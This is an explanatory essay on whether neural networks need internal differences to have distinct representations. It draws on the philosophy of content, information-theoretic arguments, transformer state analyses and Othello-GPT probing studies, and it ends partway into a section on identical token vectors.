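# Must a neural network differ internally in order to have distinct representations?

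## What does it mean to say that a network has two distinct representations?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in these steps, adjusting them until the outputs are right often enough. The network's developers can then read every number, but they don't know what most of them are for. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out, and they often describe their findings in terms of representation. They might say that one part of the network represents fur and another represents wheels, or that the network represents a dog in one photograph and a wolf in another.

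Saying that a network has two distinct representations requires a standard for counting representations and telling them apart. One possible standard is that representations differ only if the network's internal states differ. On a rival standard, representations can differ even if those states are the same, because the states are related to different things, such as the objects that normally cause them, the training data, or the use people make of the output. Philosophers have argued over a parallel choice for human minds since the 1970s. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because the words "distinct", "representation" and "internal" each have several meanings.

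### Inside a small classifier

A network that sorts photographs into a few hundred categories is made of units (also called neurons) arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The activations for a whole layer are *h* = σ(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the incoming numbers, *W* the weights, *b* the constants and σ the simple function. After training, the network uses the same weights for every photograph but computes new activations for each one.

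A layer with 500 units produces a list of 500 numbers for each photograph, which one can picture as a point in a 500-dimensional space called activation space. A "direction" in this space is a particular mixture of units in fixed proportions.

Suppose that unit 41, deep in the classifier, has an activation near 0 for cars and teapots and near 6 for beagles and poodles. A researcher says that unit 41 stands for dogs.

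### Vehicle, content and the word "feature"

The researcher's remark is about an internal state, the high activation of unit 41, and what that state represents, which is dogs or the presence of a dog. Philosophers call the state the vehicle and what it represents the content. The philosopher Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, recommended this distinction to interpretability researchers because their favourite word, "feature", is used for both. He quotes a 2020 paper on image models by Olah and colleagues, which contains the sentence "Features are connected by weights". Features in this sense are inside the network. The same paper also describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of dogs. A 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues mostly uses the word for properties of the input, such as the colour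 red or a dog snout, but occasionally for neurons or directions in activation space.

Usage of "feature" has not settled since. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and calls the direction that encodes it a "feature vector". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) instead uses "feature" for neurons, directions and parts of circuits (the subnetworks behind a particular behaviour), all of which are internal units that a researcher can intervene on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, also treat features as internal, defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. So a report that a classifier has "two dog features" could mean either that two of its internal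 units stand for dogs or that it detects snouts and ears.

"Representation" is nearly as ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that in machine learning it often means any pattern of activations between input and output. Philosophers reserve it for states whose function is to carry content about something outside the system. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts notions of representation into three levels. The most permissive counts a state as representing whatever it carries information about. A stricter notion adds that the information must be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later processing could use, and the strictest requires that the system actually use it. The paper usefully keeps the neutral term "internal state" for states that may or may not qualify.

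The choice of level affects the main question. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. On the permissive notion, the cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, and a bit of texture, all at once. Unit 41 would likewise represent dogs, fur, and perhaps lawns, if the dogs in the photographs tend to stand on lawns. A single activation of a single unit then has dozens of distinct contents. So anyone who thinks that distinct contents need distinct internal states must have a stricter notion in mind, and denying that claim is interesting only on a stricter notion too.

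A stricter notion could draw on philosophical theories of content. According to Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, most of these theories appeal to information, to use, or to both. Information concerns the things in the world that cause a state under the relevant conditions (possibly those of training), while use concerns the processing and behaviour that the state drives. Neither these causes nor these effects are part of the state itself.

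### Intrinsic and relational differences

The mass of a bag of flour is an intrinsic property because it depends only on the bag and its contents. Being a widow is an extrinsic property. Xanthippe became a widow when her husband Socrates died, and she would have become one even if nothing in her had changed at that moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002), which uses the widow example, also gives a test that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. Perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, but duplicates in different surroundings can differ in their other properties.

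The same article cautions that "relational" is not quite the opposite of "intrinsic", because an intrinsic property can consist in a relation among a thing's own parts. Having longer legs than arms, for example, is intrinsic to a person because it depends only on that person's body. The distinction is especially relevant to neural networks, which consist largely of relations among their parts. The connection from unit 41 to the output "dog" is intrinsic to the whole network but not to unit 41, since the output lies outside that unit.

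Someone could change only the weights after unit 41's layer, so that a high activation of unit 41 now pushes the output towards "cat". If the classifier is then shown the same beagle, unit 41 still goes to 6, and every other unit in its layer also takes the same value as before. The state is intrinsically the same, even though the network around it has changed. If use helps to fix content, it is at least arguable that the 6 no longer stands for dogs.

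The mathematics is simplest in a network with two layers of weights and no function σ, where the hidden activations are *h* = *W*₁*x* and the output is *y* = *W*₂*h*. Changing *W*₂ changes what the network computes but does not change *h*. Conversely, for any invertible matrix *A*, replacing *W*₁ with *AW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from *h* to *Ah* but keeps the output the same, because *A*⁻¹ and *A* cancel. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses networks of this sort and concludes that function and hidden-layer representation can each change without the other, where "representation" loosely means any pattern of activations.

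The tampered classifier differs internally from the original, though not in unit 41, so it is consistent with the view that distinct representations need a difference somewhere in the network. It conflicts with the view that the difference must be in the single state itself, unless unit 41 still stands for dogs while it drives the label "cat". Any version of the claim therefore has to specify whether "internal" means internal to one state or internal to the network.

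### Supervenience

Supervenience is the technical word for "no difference here without a difference there." Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, explains it with a dollar bill. The shapes on the bill supervene on the arrangement of the ink, because the shapes can't differ unless the arrangement does. Being a genuine dollar doesn't supervene on the arrangement of the ink. A perfect counterfeit has the same ink in the same places as a genuine dollar, but it isn't genuine, because that also depends on who printed the bill and where.

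The internal-difference requirement is the claim that what a network represents supervenes on its internal states. If *s* is the internal state and *c* the content, then for any two cases 1 and 2, *s*₁ = *s*₂ implies *c*₁ = *c*₂. The dispute is over whether content depends only on the network's internal state, as the shapes on a dollar bill depend only on the bill, or also on facts outside the network, as being a dollar depends on facts outside the bill.

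The requirement allows internal states to differ without a difference in content. Unit 41 may be at 6.1 for a beagle and 5.8 for a poodle and stand for a dog both times. Supervenience also doesn't explain anything. Bennett stresses that it is a pattern of covariation, and that two things can covary even if neither determines the other. This could be true of networks. A classifier trained on photographs of wolves will almost always have different weights from one trained on photographs of dogs, so contents and internal states could covary in every network anyone ever builds, even if training history fixed the content. The requirement is stronger than that, because it rules out a difference in content between any internally identical networks, including networks that nobody will build.

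### Two of what?

If a representation is a vehicle with a content, "two distinct representations" can mean two vehicles, two contents, or two pairings of a vehicle with a content. These three ways of counting give different results even in very simple cases. Suppose unit 87 is another unit in the same layer.

| Case | Vehicles | Contents | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units 41 and 87 both stand for dogs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
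| Unit 41 stands for dogs and also for lawnmowers | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit 41 stands for dogs, unit 87 for cats | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If we count representations by their vehicles, distinct representations trivially require an internal difference, because vehicles are internal states or patterns. Even if units 41 and 87 both have an activation of 6, they occupy different places in the network, and that is an internal difference. An interpretability paper that locates two directions in activation space has shown that there are two candidate vehicles, and philosophers of any school can accept that.

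The dispute begins when we count representations by content, because the same internal state might stand for dogs in one case and something else in another. Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it is strongly active for two unrelated concepts and, on the definition Barez and colleagues give, intervening on those activations affects the behaviour associated with each. Such neurons are common, but the one in the table's middle row shows only that a single *unit* can serve two contents. A photograph of a dog and a photograph of a lawnmower that both put unit 41 at 6 will nearly always put other units at different values. This leaves open whether the network as a whole can be in the same state and represent different things.

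Counting representations as pairings of a vehicle with a content raises no new dispute. If two pairings have different vehicles, the network trivially differs internally. If they have the same vehicle and different contents, the answer depends on the contested question about content. It is still useful to count pairings separately, because "it has two representations of dogs" makes sense only as a remark about vehicles or pairings.

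### What is compared with what

What it means to require an internal difference also depends on what is being compared. Suppose a single photograph shows a dog on the left and a cat on the right, and the classifier represents both. The network has only one total state at that moment, so any internal difference must be between parts or aspects of that state, such as units 41 and 87, or two directions that run through the same units. A requirement that total states differ therefore doesn't apply to this case, while a requirement that parts or aspects differ is substantive and could well be false.

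The comparison may also be between the same classifier at two times, such as when it is shown a husky on Monday and a wolf on Tuesday. Its weights are the same on both days, so only its activations can differ. The requirement that distinct representations involve an internal difference therefore implies that if all the activations match, the classifier represents the same thing on both days.

The remaining comparison is between a network and its duplicate, meaning a second network with the same architecture, weights and activations. By definition, the two do not differ internally, so any difference in content would have to come from outside them. The best-known thought experiments in this area, such as Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, are about duplicates. The definition matters because "internal duplicate" is less clear for software than for people. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien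 Content and Alien Metasemantics*, ask whether two copies of a network on computers of different power are internal duplicates, and whether a database that a system regularly consults is inside or outside it. Under the definition used here, the computer makes no difference and the database is outside.

The answer for one comparison does not settle the others. Someone could consistently hold that duplicate networks in different surroundings represent different things, and also that within one network, if its surroundings and history are held fixed, every change in content from Monday to Tuesday comes with a change in activations. The second claim is much closer to what interpretability researchers need in their daily work.

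### A difference that exists and a difference that someone has found

The claim that distinct representations require an internal difference is about networks, while the claim that nobody should speak of distinct representations until they have found such a difference is about evidence. A person can accept either claim without the other.

Suppose a researcher finds that unit 41 has an activation of 6 for both the husky and the wolf. The classifier may still differ internally between the two, in other units or in a combination of units. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about refusal in language models. Researchers have found a direction in activation space that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but other structures that nobody has identified may also be involved. A researcher can also know that an internal difference exists without examining the network's activations.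 If the classifier outputs "dog" for the husky and "wolf" for the wolf, and the computation has no random element, then the activations must have differed somewhere along the way.

It is unusually easy to check whether a network's internal states differ, because a researcher can record every activation for both photographs and compare the two lists. The lists will almost never match exactly, even for two photographs of the same beagle, so finding *some* difference is very weak evidence of distinct contents. The hard part is showing that a particular difference has something to do with dogs and wolves. Researchers usually try to show this with probes, which read internal states, and interventions, which change them.

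### The two main views

Internalism is the view that content supervenes on the intrinsic properties of whoever or whatever has it, and externalism denies this. Philosophers call content narrow if it supervenes on those properties and wide if it depends partly on the surroundings.

For the classifier, an internalist might say that unit 41 stands for something like "thing with this sort of look", and that every duplicate of the classifier has a unit with exactly that content. This view is attractive because what a network does next depends on its present state and its next input, so duplicates given the same inputs produce the same outputs, whatever their histories. Content that differed between them would seem to add nothing to an explanation of what either one does. Narrow content also suits a researcher who has all of a network's numbers but knows little about where it came from. Chalmers,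 who thinks that mental states have both kinds of content, suggests that narrow content may be enough for many of the purposes of interpretability. An interpreter can usually use "the clear liquid around here" where wide content would mention water.

An externalist replies that "thing with this sort of look" leaves out what people most want to know, which is what the classifier is about. On this view, unit 41 is a unit for dogs because of its connection with dogs, which appeared in the training photographs and which activate it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book by Cappelen and Dever, argues that theories of this broad kind are worth trying on AI systems, because looking inside a system reveals only numbers, much as looking inside a skull reveals only electrical impulses. In one of the book's examples, a network that detects stop signs has a red light that blinks when it reaches the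 right state. Its programmer decides one day that the light will signal giraffes, but changes nothing in the code. Surely this does not make the network a very bad giraffe detector. But the example counts only against the idea that the programmer's intentions determine what the network represents. An externalist can say that the training on stop signs still fixes the content, and an internalist can say that the network's unchanged internals do.

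Philosophers disagree about this even for people. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority called themselves externalists. Cappelen and Dever doubt that either view is necessarily true. The classic arguments for externalism start from how human speakers behave. For instance, speakers let experts correct them about what their words refer to. Internalism might fit the language of speakers who never did so. If that is right, the answer for human thought need not apply to a network, and it may differ between networks.

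## Can a network tell two things apart without an internal difference?

Here, a network tells two inputs apart if it gives them different outputs, or at least does so more reliably than chance. The main argument for the internal-difference requirement starts from the fact that no network can do this unless its states differ.

A network's output on an input *x* can be written as *g*(*h*(*x*)), where *h*(*x*) is the network's state partway through its computation and *g* is everything the network does after that point. If *h*(*x*₁) = *h*(*x*₂), then *g*(*h*(*x*₁)) = *g*(*h*(*x*₂)), because a function gives only one result for each argument. For the same reason, every layer in between has the same state for both inputs. This holds regardless of how the network was trained or what its states mean.

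Vision scientists have relied on a similar argument for decades. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* (Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon, 2013) quotes the physiologist Brindley's version, which is that a person can't report different sensations from two stimuli if the signals that reach the brain from the sense organs are physically the same for both. The eye has three classes of cone cell, so two lights that affect all three identically must look the same, even if they contain different wavelengths. But two lights can also affect the cones differently and still look the same, since the brain may lose the difference later.

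### Two inputs, one state

A network that takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and has one hidden unit, *h* = ReLU(*a* + *b*), cannot tell the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) apart. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so both inputs set the unit to 1, and no later layer can separate them, however large it is. Adding a second hidden unit, ReLU(*a* − *b*), fixes this because its value is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second.

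| Input (*a*, *b*) | ReLU(*a* + *b*) | ReLU(*a* − *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |

The argument can also be stated in terms of information. If *X* is the input and *Y* the output, then I(*X*;*Y*) ≤ I(*X*;*h*), where I is the number of bits that one quantity carries about another. The output can't carry more information about the input than *h*, the state it was computed from. If the four inputs in the table are equally likely, identifying one takes 2 bits. The two units together carry all 2 bits, but the first unit alone carries 1.5, so an output computed only from the first unit can't carry more than 1.5.

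This is the data processing inequality, and *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) applies it at every layer of an ordinary layered network. Later layers can still be more useful than earlier ones because, as Baker and colleagues point out, processing can't add information but can put it into a more usable form. For example, a simple probe may detect dogs easily from a late layer but fail on the raw pixels, although the pixels carry at least as much information about dogs.

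Large networks can have nearly the same activations for images that look nothing alike to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, recorded a network's activations for a natural image at one stage, then adjusted random noise until the network's activations at that stage were nearly the same. The later stages then matched too, and the network gave both images the same label. People sorting the adjusted images into 16 categories did worse the later the matched stage was, and were close to chance for the latest stages. The matches were very good but not perfect, so these are cases of *h*(*x*₁) ≈ *h*(*x*₂). How much the small difference matters depends on what later computations can do with it.

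### How small a difference can be and still count

Suppose the state is a single noisy number whose values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) for each of two equally likely inputs, with the same spread but different means. The best rule for telling the inputs apart is to put a threshold halfway between the means and guess according to which side the number falls on. This rule is right with probability Φ(*d*/2), where *d* is the distance between the means in standard deviations and Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. That is about 52% for *d* = 0.1, which is barely better than chance, 69% for *d* = 1, and 98% for *d* = 4. Averaging 100 independent readings of the state would raise *d* from 0.1 to 1.

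With noise, the argument is about probabilities. If two inputs produce the same distribution of states, nothing downstream can do better than chance at telling them apart, but a slight difference between the distributions makes slightly better performance possible. Morgan and colleagues likewise define discrimination in people as performance significantly above chance.

Most artificial networks compute without noise, but they round their numbers. Researchers have studied how much this matters for language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a transformer, the standard design for such models, has smooth components and its training starts from random weights, different prompts produce different final states with probability one. The weights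 that give two particular prompts the same final state form an infinitely thin set, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Random starting weights fall outside this set, and ordinary training steps don't move them into it.

The collision in the table is of this fragile kind. It occurs only when the weights on *a* and *b* are exactly equal, so changing one to 1.01 would separate (1, 0) from (0, 1). But ReLU also merges some inputs robustly. ReLU(*a* − *b*) is 0 for both (0, 1) and (0, 2), and stays 0 if the weights change a little. This is why the proof assumes smooth functions.

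The proof is about exact numbers, so it leaves open how close two states can get. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the recorded states of a version of the same model. Rounding to 8 bits produced no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits, which leaves 16 levels for each number, gave 1,713 pairs of prompts identical states. He rounded the states after the model had run, so the differences were still present in the model itself.

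Rounding can also remove differences inside a working model. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the influence of position fades with distance, the final states of a text and of the same text with its last token repeated become arbitrarily close as the text grows. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the final states of two strings of ones, one a digit longer than the other, approached the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. Below that limit, the model has to make the same prediction for both strings, so it can't count the ones correctly in both. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. These findings are consistent with the result of Nikolaou and colleagues, whose proof assumes exact arithmetic and whose experiment used samples of ordinary text and code.

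### What has to be included in the state

The argument fails if *h* leaves out anything that affects the output, such as the second unit in the table. *h* must therefore include every unit in a cut, a set of units that every path from input to output passes through.

In a simple layered network, any single layer is a cut, but many networks have connections that skip layers. *D2RL* (2020) proposes a network design for agents that learn by trial and error, in which later layers receive the original input again. The data processing inequality then applies to the layer together with the copied input, which is a more accurate description than the paper's, which says the design overcomes the inequality. For the same reason, Feather and colleagues matched activations only at stages where all of a network's branches come together.

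Checking the units at a cut one at a time can also miss a difference. Suppose two units each take the value 0 or 1 at random, but always agree when the picture shows a dog and always disagree when it shows a wolf. Each unit is 1 half the time for either animal, so you can only tell which animal is shown by looking at both units together.

In a language model, the cut must also include what the model has stored for earlier tokens. For each token, the model computes and stores lists of numbers called keys and values at every layer. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to determine which earlier tokens matter, and mixes in their values. This is the only step that links one token to another, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains. For example, suppose the model reads "The dog slept because it" or "The wolf slept because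 it", and each word is one token. When the model starts on "it", the numbers for that token are the same in both cases, and the difference is in the keys and values stored for the earlier words.

A stored difference need not affect the next prediction. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the activations at each position both help to predict the next token and produce keys and values for all later positions. So two texts could lead to nearly the same prediction now but very different ones a page later. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) shows that the stored keys and values from all layers together form an exact state of the model, which means that they and the next token determine the next state.

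Chatbots usually add randomness by drawing each token from the predicted probabilities, so two runs from the same state can print "dog" and "wolf". For the argument to cover single runs, the state has to include the random draw. But a draw unrelated to the input doesn't help the model tell inputs apart. Over many runs, each word would appear as often for one animal as for the other. If the comparison is between two networks, or one network before and after training, the state also has to include the weights, since otherwise *g* may change.

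An agent with access to a clock can act differently at two moments even if its memory is the same at both. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) studies simple agents with a fixed number of memory states. In one of its problems, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent can either listen or open a door. An agent with just one memory state can listen at the first step and open a door at the second if its rule can refer to a clock. Without the clock, a one-state agent that follows a fixed rule has to do the same thing every time. Nixon doesn't count the clock as part of the agent's memory.

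### An agent that keeps notes in a file

Many AI agents consist of a language model and a program that lets it read and write files. Suppose one run of such an agent ends by writing "the left door is safe" in a file, and another ends by writing "the right door is safe". The program then clears all stored keys and values. Both runs later resume with the same weights and the same instruction to read the notes and carry on. Their activations match exactly until the model reads the file. The different words then produce different activations, and the agent opens a different door in each run.

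The network differs internally by the time it treats the two cases differently, so this is not a counterexample to the discrimination argument. Overnight, though, the only difference is in the file, which is internal only if we count the network's notes as part of the system.

Some researchers count external memory as part of the agent, while others count it as part of the environment. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes an agent with two components, a set of memory bits and a learner that reads and changes them. If there are enough bits, the best memoryless policy for the learner makes "the entire agent" behave optimally. *The act of remembering* (2020) instead puts the memory in the environment, where the agent observes it and acts on it. The computation can be the same under either description. Baker and colleagues allow that the "internal" could include the body or parts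 of the environment.

The mathematics works for either boundary, as long as everything that affects later behaviour is inside it or comes in as input. But moving the boundary mid-argument isn't legitimate. Someone who enlarges the system whenever a relevant difference turns up outside it will always find an internal difference, so requiring one rules nothing out. If we draw the boundary around the network, with its weights, activations and stored keys and values, the file is outside.

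The agent's notes are still weak evidence against the requirement. The two files contain different words, so if they represent different things, they do so with different vehicles outside the network. An internalist about the larger system, which includes the files, can accept that. A counterexample would need the same vehicle, in the same total state, to have different contents.

### From treatment to content

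The argument proves that any difference in how a network treats its inputs requires a difference in its state. To establish the internal-difference requirement, which concerns differences in content, a defender must also assume that a difference in content always makes a difference to how the network treats its inputs, and no theorem about functions establishes that.

Suppose a camera photographs two husky twins, Rex and Max, and the two files happen to match pixel for pixel. One is a photograph of Rex and the other of Max, because of which dog stood in front of the lens. A classifier goes into exactly the same state for both. That state may represent only a dog of a certain appearance, in which case the content is the same. Or, like the photograph, it may be about whichever dog caused it, in which case the content differs. The equation *g*(*h*(*x*₁)) = *g*(*h*(*x*₂)) doesn't settle which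 is right, because it includes nothing about the causes of *x*₁ and *x*₂. It also doesn't settle what duplicates in different surroundings represent.

A similar dispute exists about perception. *The Machine behind the Stage* argues that seeing something and hallucinating it are the same mental state if the brain activity is the same, even though the causes differ. Some reply that the two states differ in representational content, but the paper dismisses this as an unnecessary complication. The paper may be right, but the shared brain activity doesn't establish that, since those who give the reply accept that the activity is shared.

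Even when everyone agrees that the content is the same, the argument doesn't establish what that content is. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds identically to faces and to objects that look like faces, such as some electrical outlets. The response could represent "a face or something face-like" and be correct both times, or it could represent a face and misrepresent the outlet. They choose between these interpretations by asking what the area is for, which depends on its tasks and surroundings.

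A defender could try to make the missing premise true by definition. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, say that an internal structure represents a distinction when variation in the structure systematically tracks some regularity and plays a reproducible part in the network's computation. On this definition, a network in one state can't be on both sides of a distinction at once. But the tracking takes place within "a defined class of contexts", and the same structure could track dogs in one class and wolves in another. So even a definition based on internal variation allows content to depend on something outside the network.

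## Can the same activation stand for different things at different moments?

The words "I" and "here" refer to different people and places depending on who uses them and where. If Ana says "I'm hungry" and then Ben says it, the sentence is about Ana the first time and Ben the second, but the dictionary meaning of "I" stays the same. The philosopher David Kaplan used "character" for the fixed rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and "content" for what the word refers to on a given occasion, such as Ana or Ben.

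An activation might work like this too. Suppose a unit has the value 6 at two moments, and a certain disc on a game board is black at the first and white at the second. On a *shifting* interpretation, the 6 stands first for a black disc and later for a white one. On a *constant* interpretation, it stands for something that was true both times, such as "this disc belongs to the player whose turn it is". Researchers have studied in detail a network that behaves very much like this.

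### A network trained on Othello

In the game Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change discs on the far side of the board, so it takes some effort to work out the current position from a list of moves.

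Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network learned to predict the next move in a game, with each move given as one of 60 tokens that name squares. The input never included the board, the rules or the colours of the discs. The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained a copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which is a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate was 0.02%.

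They then trained probes to tell whether a given square was black, white or empty from the 512 activations after each layer. Linear probes, which only add up the activations with fixed weights, were wrong at least 20.4% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer. On an untrained network, both kinds were wrong at least 25% of the time.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also intervened. They picked a disc and adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified it as a different colour, then let the network continue, repeating the adjustment at each later layer. In 1,000 test positions, the predicted moves then differed from the legal moves on the altered board by 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well for boards that can't occur in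 legal play. Li and colleagues concluded that the network has a nonlinear representation of the board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The first part of that conclusion has held up better than the second. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes coming across a strange unit in layer 5. It seemed to be active on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black normally plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

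Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) followed this up in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by training linear probes with discs labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". "Mine" means black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones.

| Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
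| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

The new labels also made interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into one of the mover's by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. They used the same directions regardless of whose turn it was. The average error was 0.10 moves, compared with 2.72 with no intervention.

To see why a linear probe for black and white fails on such a network, let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

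| Turn | Disc | *t* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | black | 1 | 1 |
| Black's | white | 1 | −1 |
| White's | black | −1 | −1 |
| White's | white | −1 | 1 |

The colour is the product *mt*, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe given both numbers computes *am* + *bt* + *c* and classifies the disc as black if the result is positive. Classifying both black discs correctly requires *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, and adding these gives *c* > 0. Classifying both white discs correctly requires −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0 and *a* − *b* + *c* < 0, which give *c* < 0, so no choice of weights works for all four discs. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply *m* by *t*, and Nanda guesses that Li and colleagues' probe had learned to do this.

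He also reports more direct evidence. A linear probe trained only on one player's turns reads the colours almost perfectly on those turns, and it works reasonably well on the other player's turns if you reverse its answers. So nearly the same direction in activation space corresponds to a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's.

Most later work supports this picture. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the mine/yours probes are more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that such probes succeed even on a single-layer version of the network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

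In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for structure in the 192 directions that the linear probes use, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. They could rebuild these directions from one vector for each square and three more for "current player", "opponent" and "empty". Their probe reached 99% accuracy with fewer parameters than the linear ones. If this is right, the vector for "current player" is the same on every square and on both players' turns.

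Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how accurately the board could be predicted without the network. A record of who placed the disc on each square, ignoring later colour changes, gives about 80% accuracy. In his tests, the linear black/white probe reached only 74.5%, so its score is not evidence that the network represents colours linearly. The linear mine/yours probe reached 98.6%.

All this concerns the network trained on random games. Li and colleagues trained another network on about 112,000 championship games, and it predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that later researchers found that a network trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. It is much less clear that such a network represents the board at all.

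### Does the content of "mine" change?

Both interpretations fit the accuracy figures. A high value in the "mine" direction for E6 is correct on Black's turn if E6 is black, and on White's turn if E6 is white. This is true whether the state stands for "black" and then "white" or for "the mover's disc" throughout.

The two interpretations differ on what stays the same from one move to the next. Suppose E6 is black and White's next move leaves it alone. The state for E6 is "yours" before the move, when White is to play, and "mine" afterwards, when Black is. On the shifting interpretation, the network represents the same fact, that E6 is black, in two different ways. On the constant interpretation, it represents two different facts, first that E6 holds the opponent's disc and then that it holds the mover's.

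One way to choose between the interpretations is to look at the state's causes and effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, observe that we often assign content to a vehicle because of this causal role. Black discs cause the "mine" state on half the turns and white discs on the other half, but in both cases the discs belong to the player whose turn it is. The state's effects are also the same on both players' turns, since adding the same vector changes the predicted moves in the same way. This makes sense because the legal moves stay the same if you swap the colours of all the discs and also swap whose turn it is, so later layers can work out the legal moves without knowing any colours.

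These facts favour the constant interpretation, as does the training data, which contains no colours. If White moved first and the four starting discs swapped colours, the move sequences would be the same, so "black" could at most mean "belonging to whoever moved first".

To test this further, a researcher could intervene late in the network, after it has represented the board, by changing whatever records whose turn it is and leaving the "mine" and "yours" values alone. If the predicted moves stayed the same, the later layers would be using "mine" without converting it into a colour. If the moves changed, that would lend some support to the shifting interpretation.

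### Whose turn it is

If the shifting interpretation were right, "mine" would be a counterexample to the claim that a state must change for its content to change. It would not show that the content can change while the whole network stays the same, because the network may record whose turn it is somewhere else.

Othello-GPT's activations record whose turn it is. From the activations at a single token, a nonlinear probe can read each disc's absolute colour, and a linear probe can read whether the disc is "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means it belongs to the player about to move. If a disc is both black and "mine", it must be Black's turn. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens) that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

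A player with no legal move has to pass, and the other player then moves twice in a row, so the moves in the record don't always alternate between players. The input doesn't mark passes, but Garg found that the network still predicts a legal move 98.67% of the time after a pass. A network that always alternated between the players would go wrong here, because the player who has to pass has no legal move to predict.

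Even a network that doesn't separately record whose turn it is would usually have different internal states on Black's and White's turns. The game starts with four discs and every move adds one, so if nobody has passed, the number of discs is even when Black is to move and odd when White is. A complete representation of which squares are mine, yours and empty would therefore determine whose turn it is. So although the "mine" state for E6 can be the same on both players' turns, the states for all 64 squares together must differ unless someone has passed.

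### The same vector at two places in a text

A language model computes a separate list of activations for each token, so the same list can occur at two places in one text. In many transformers, the two occurrences of "red" in "a red cup and a red hat" start with identical activations, even though one describes the cup and the other describes the hat.

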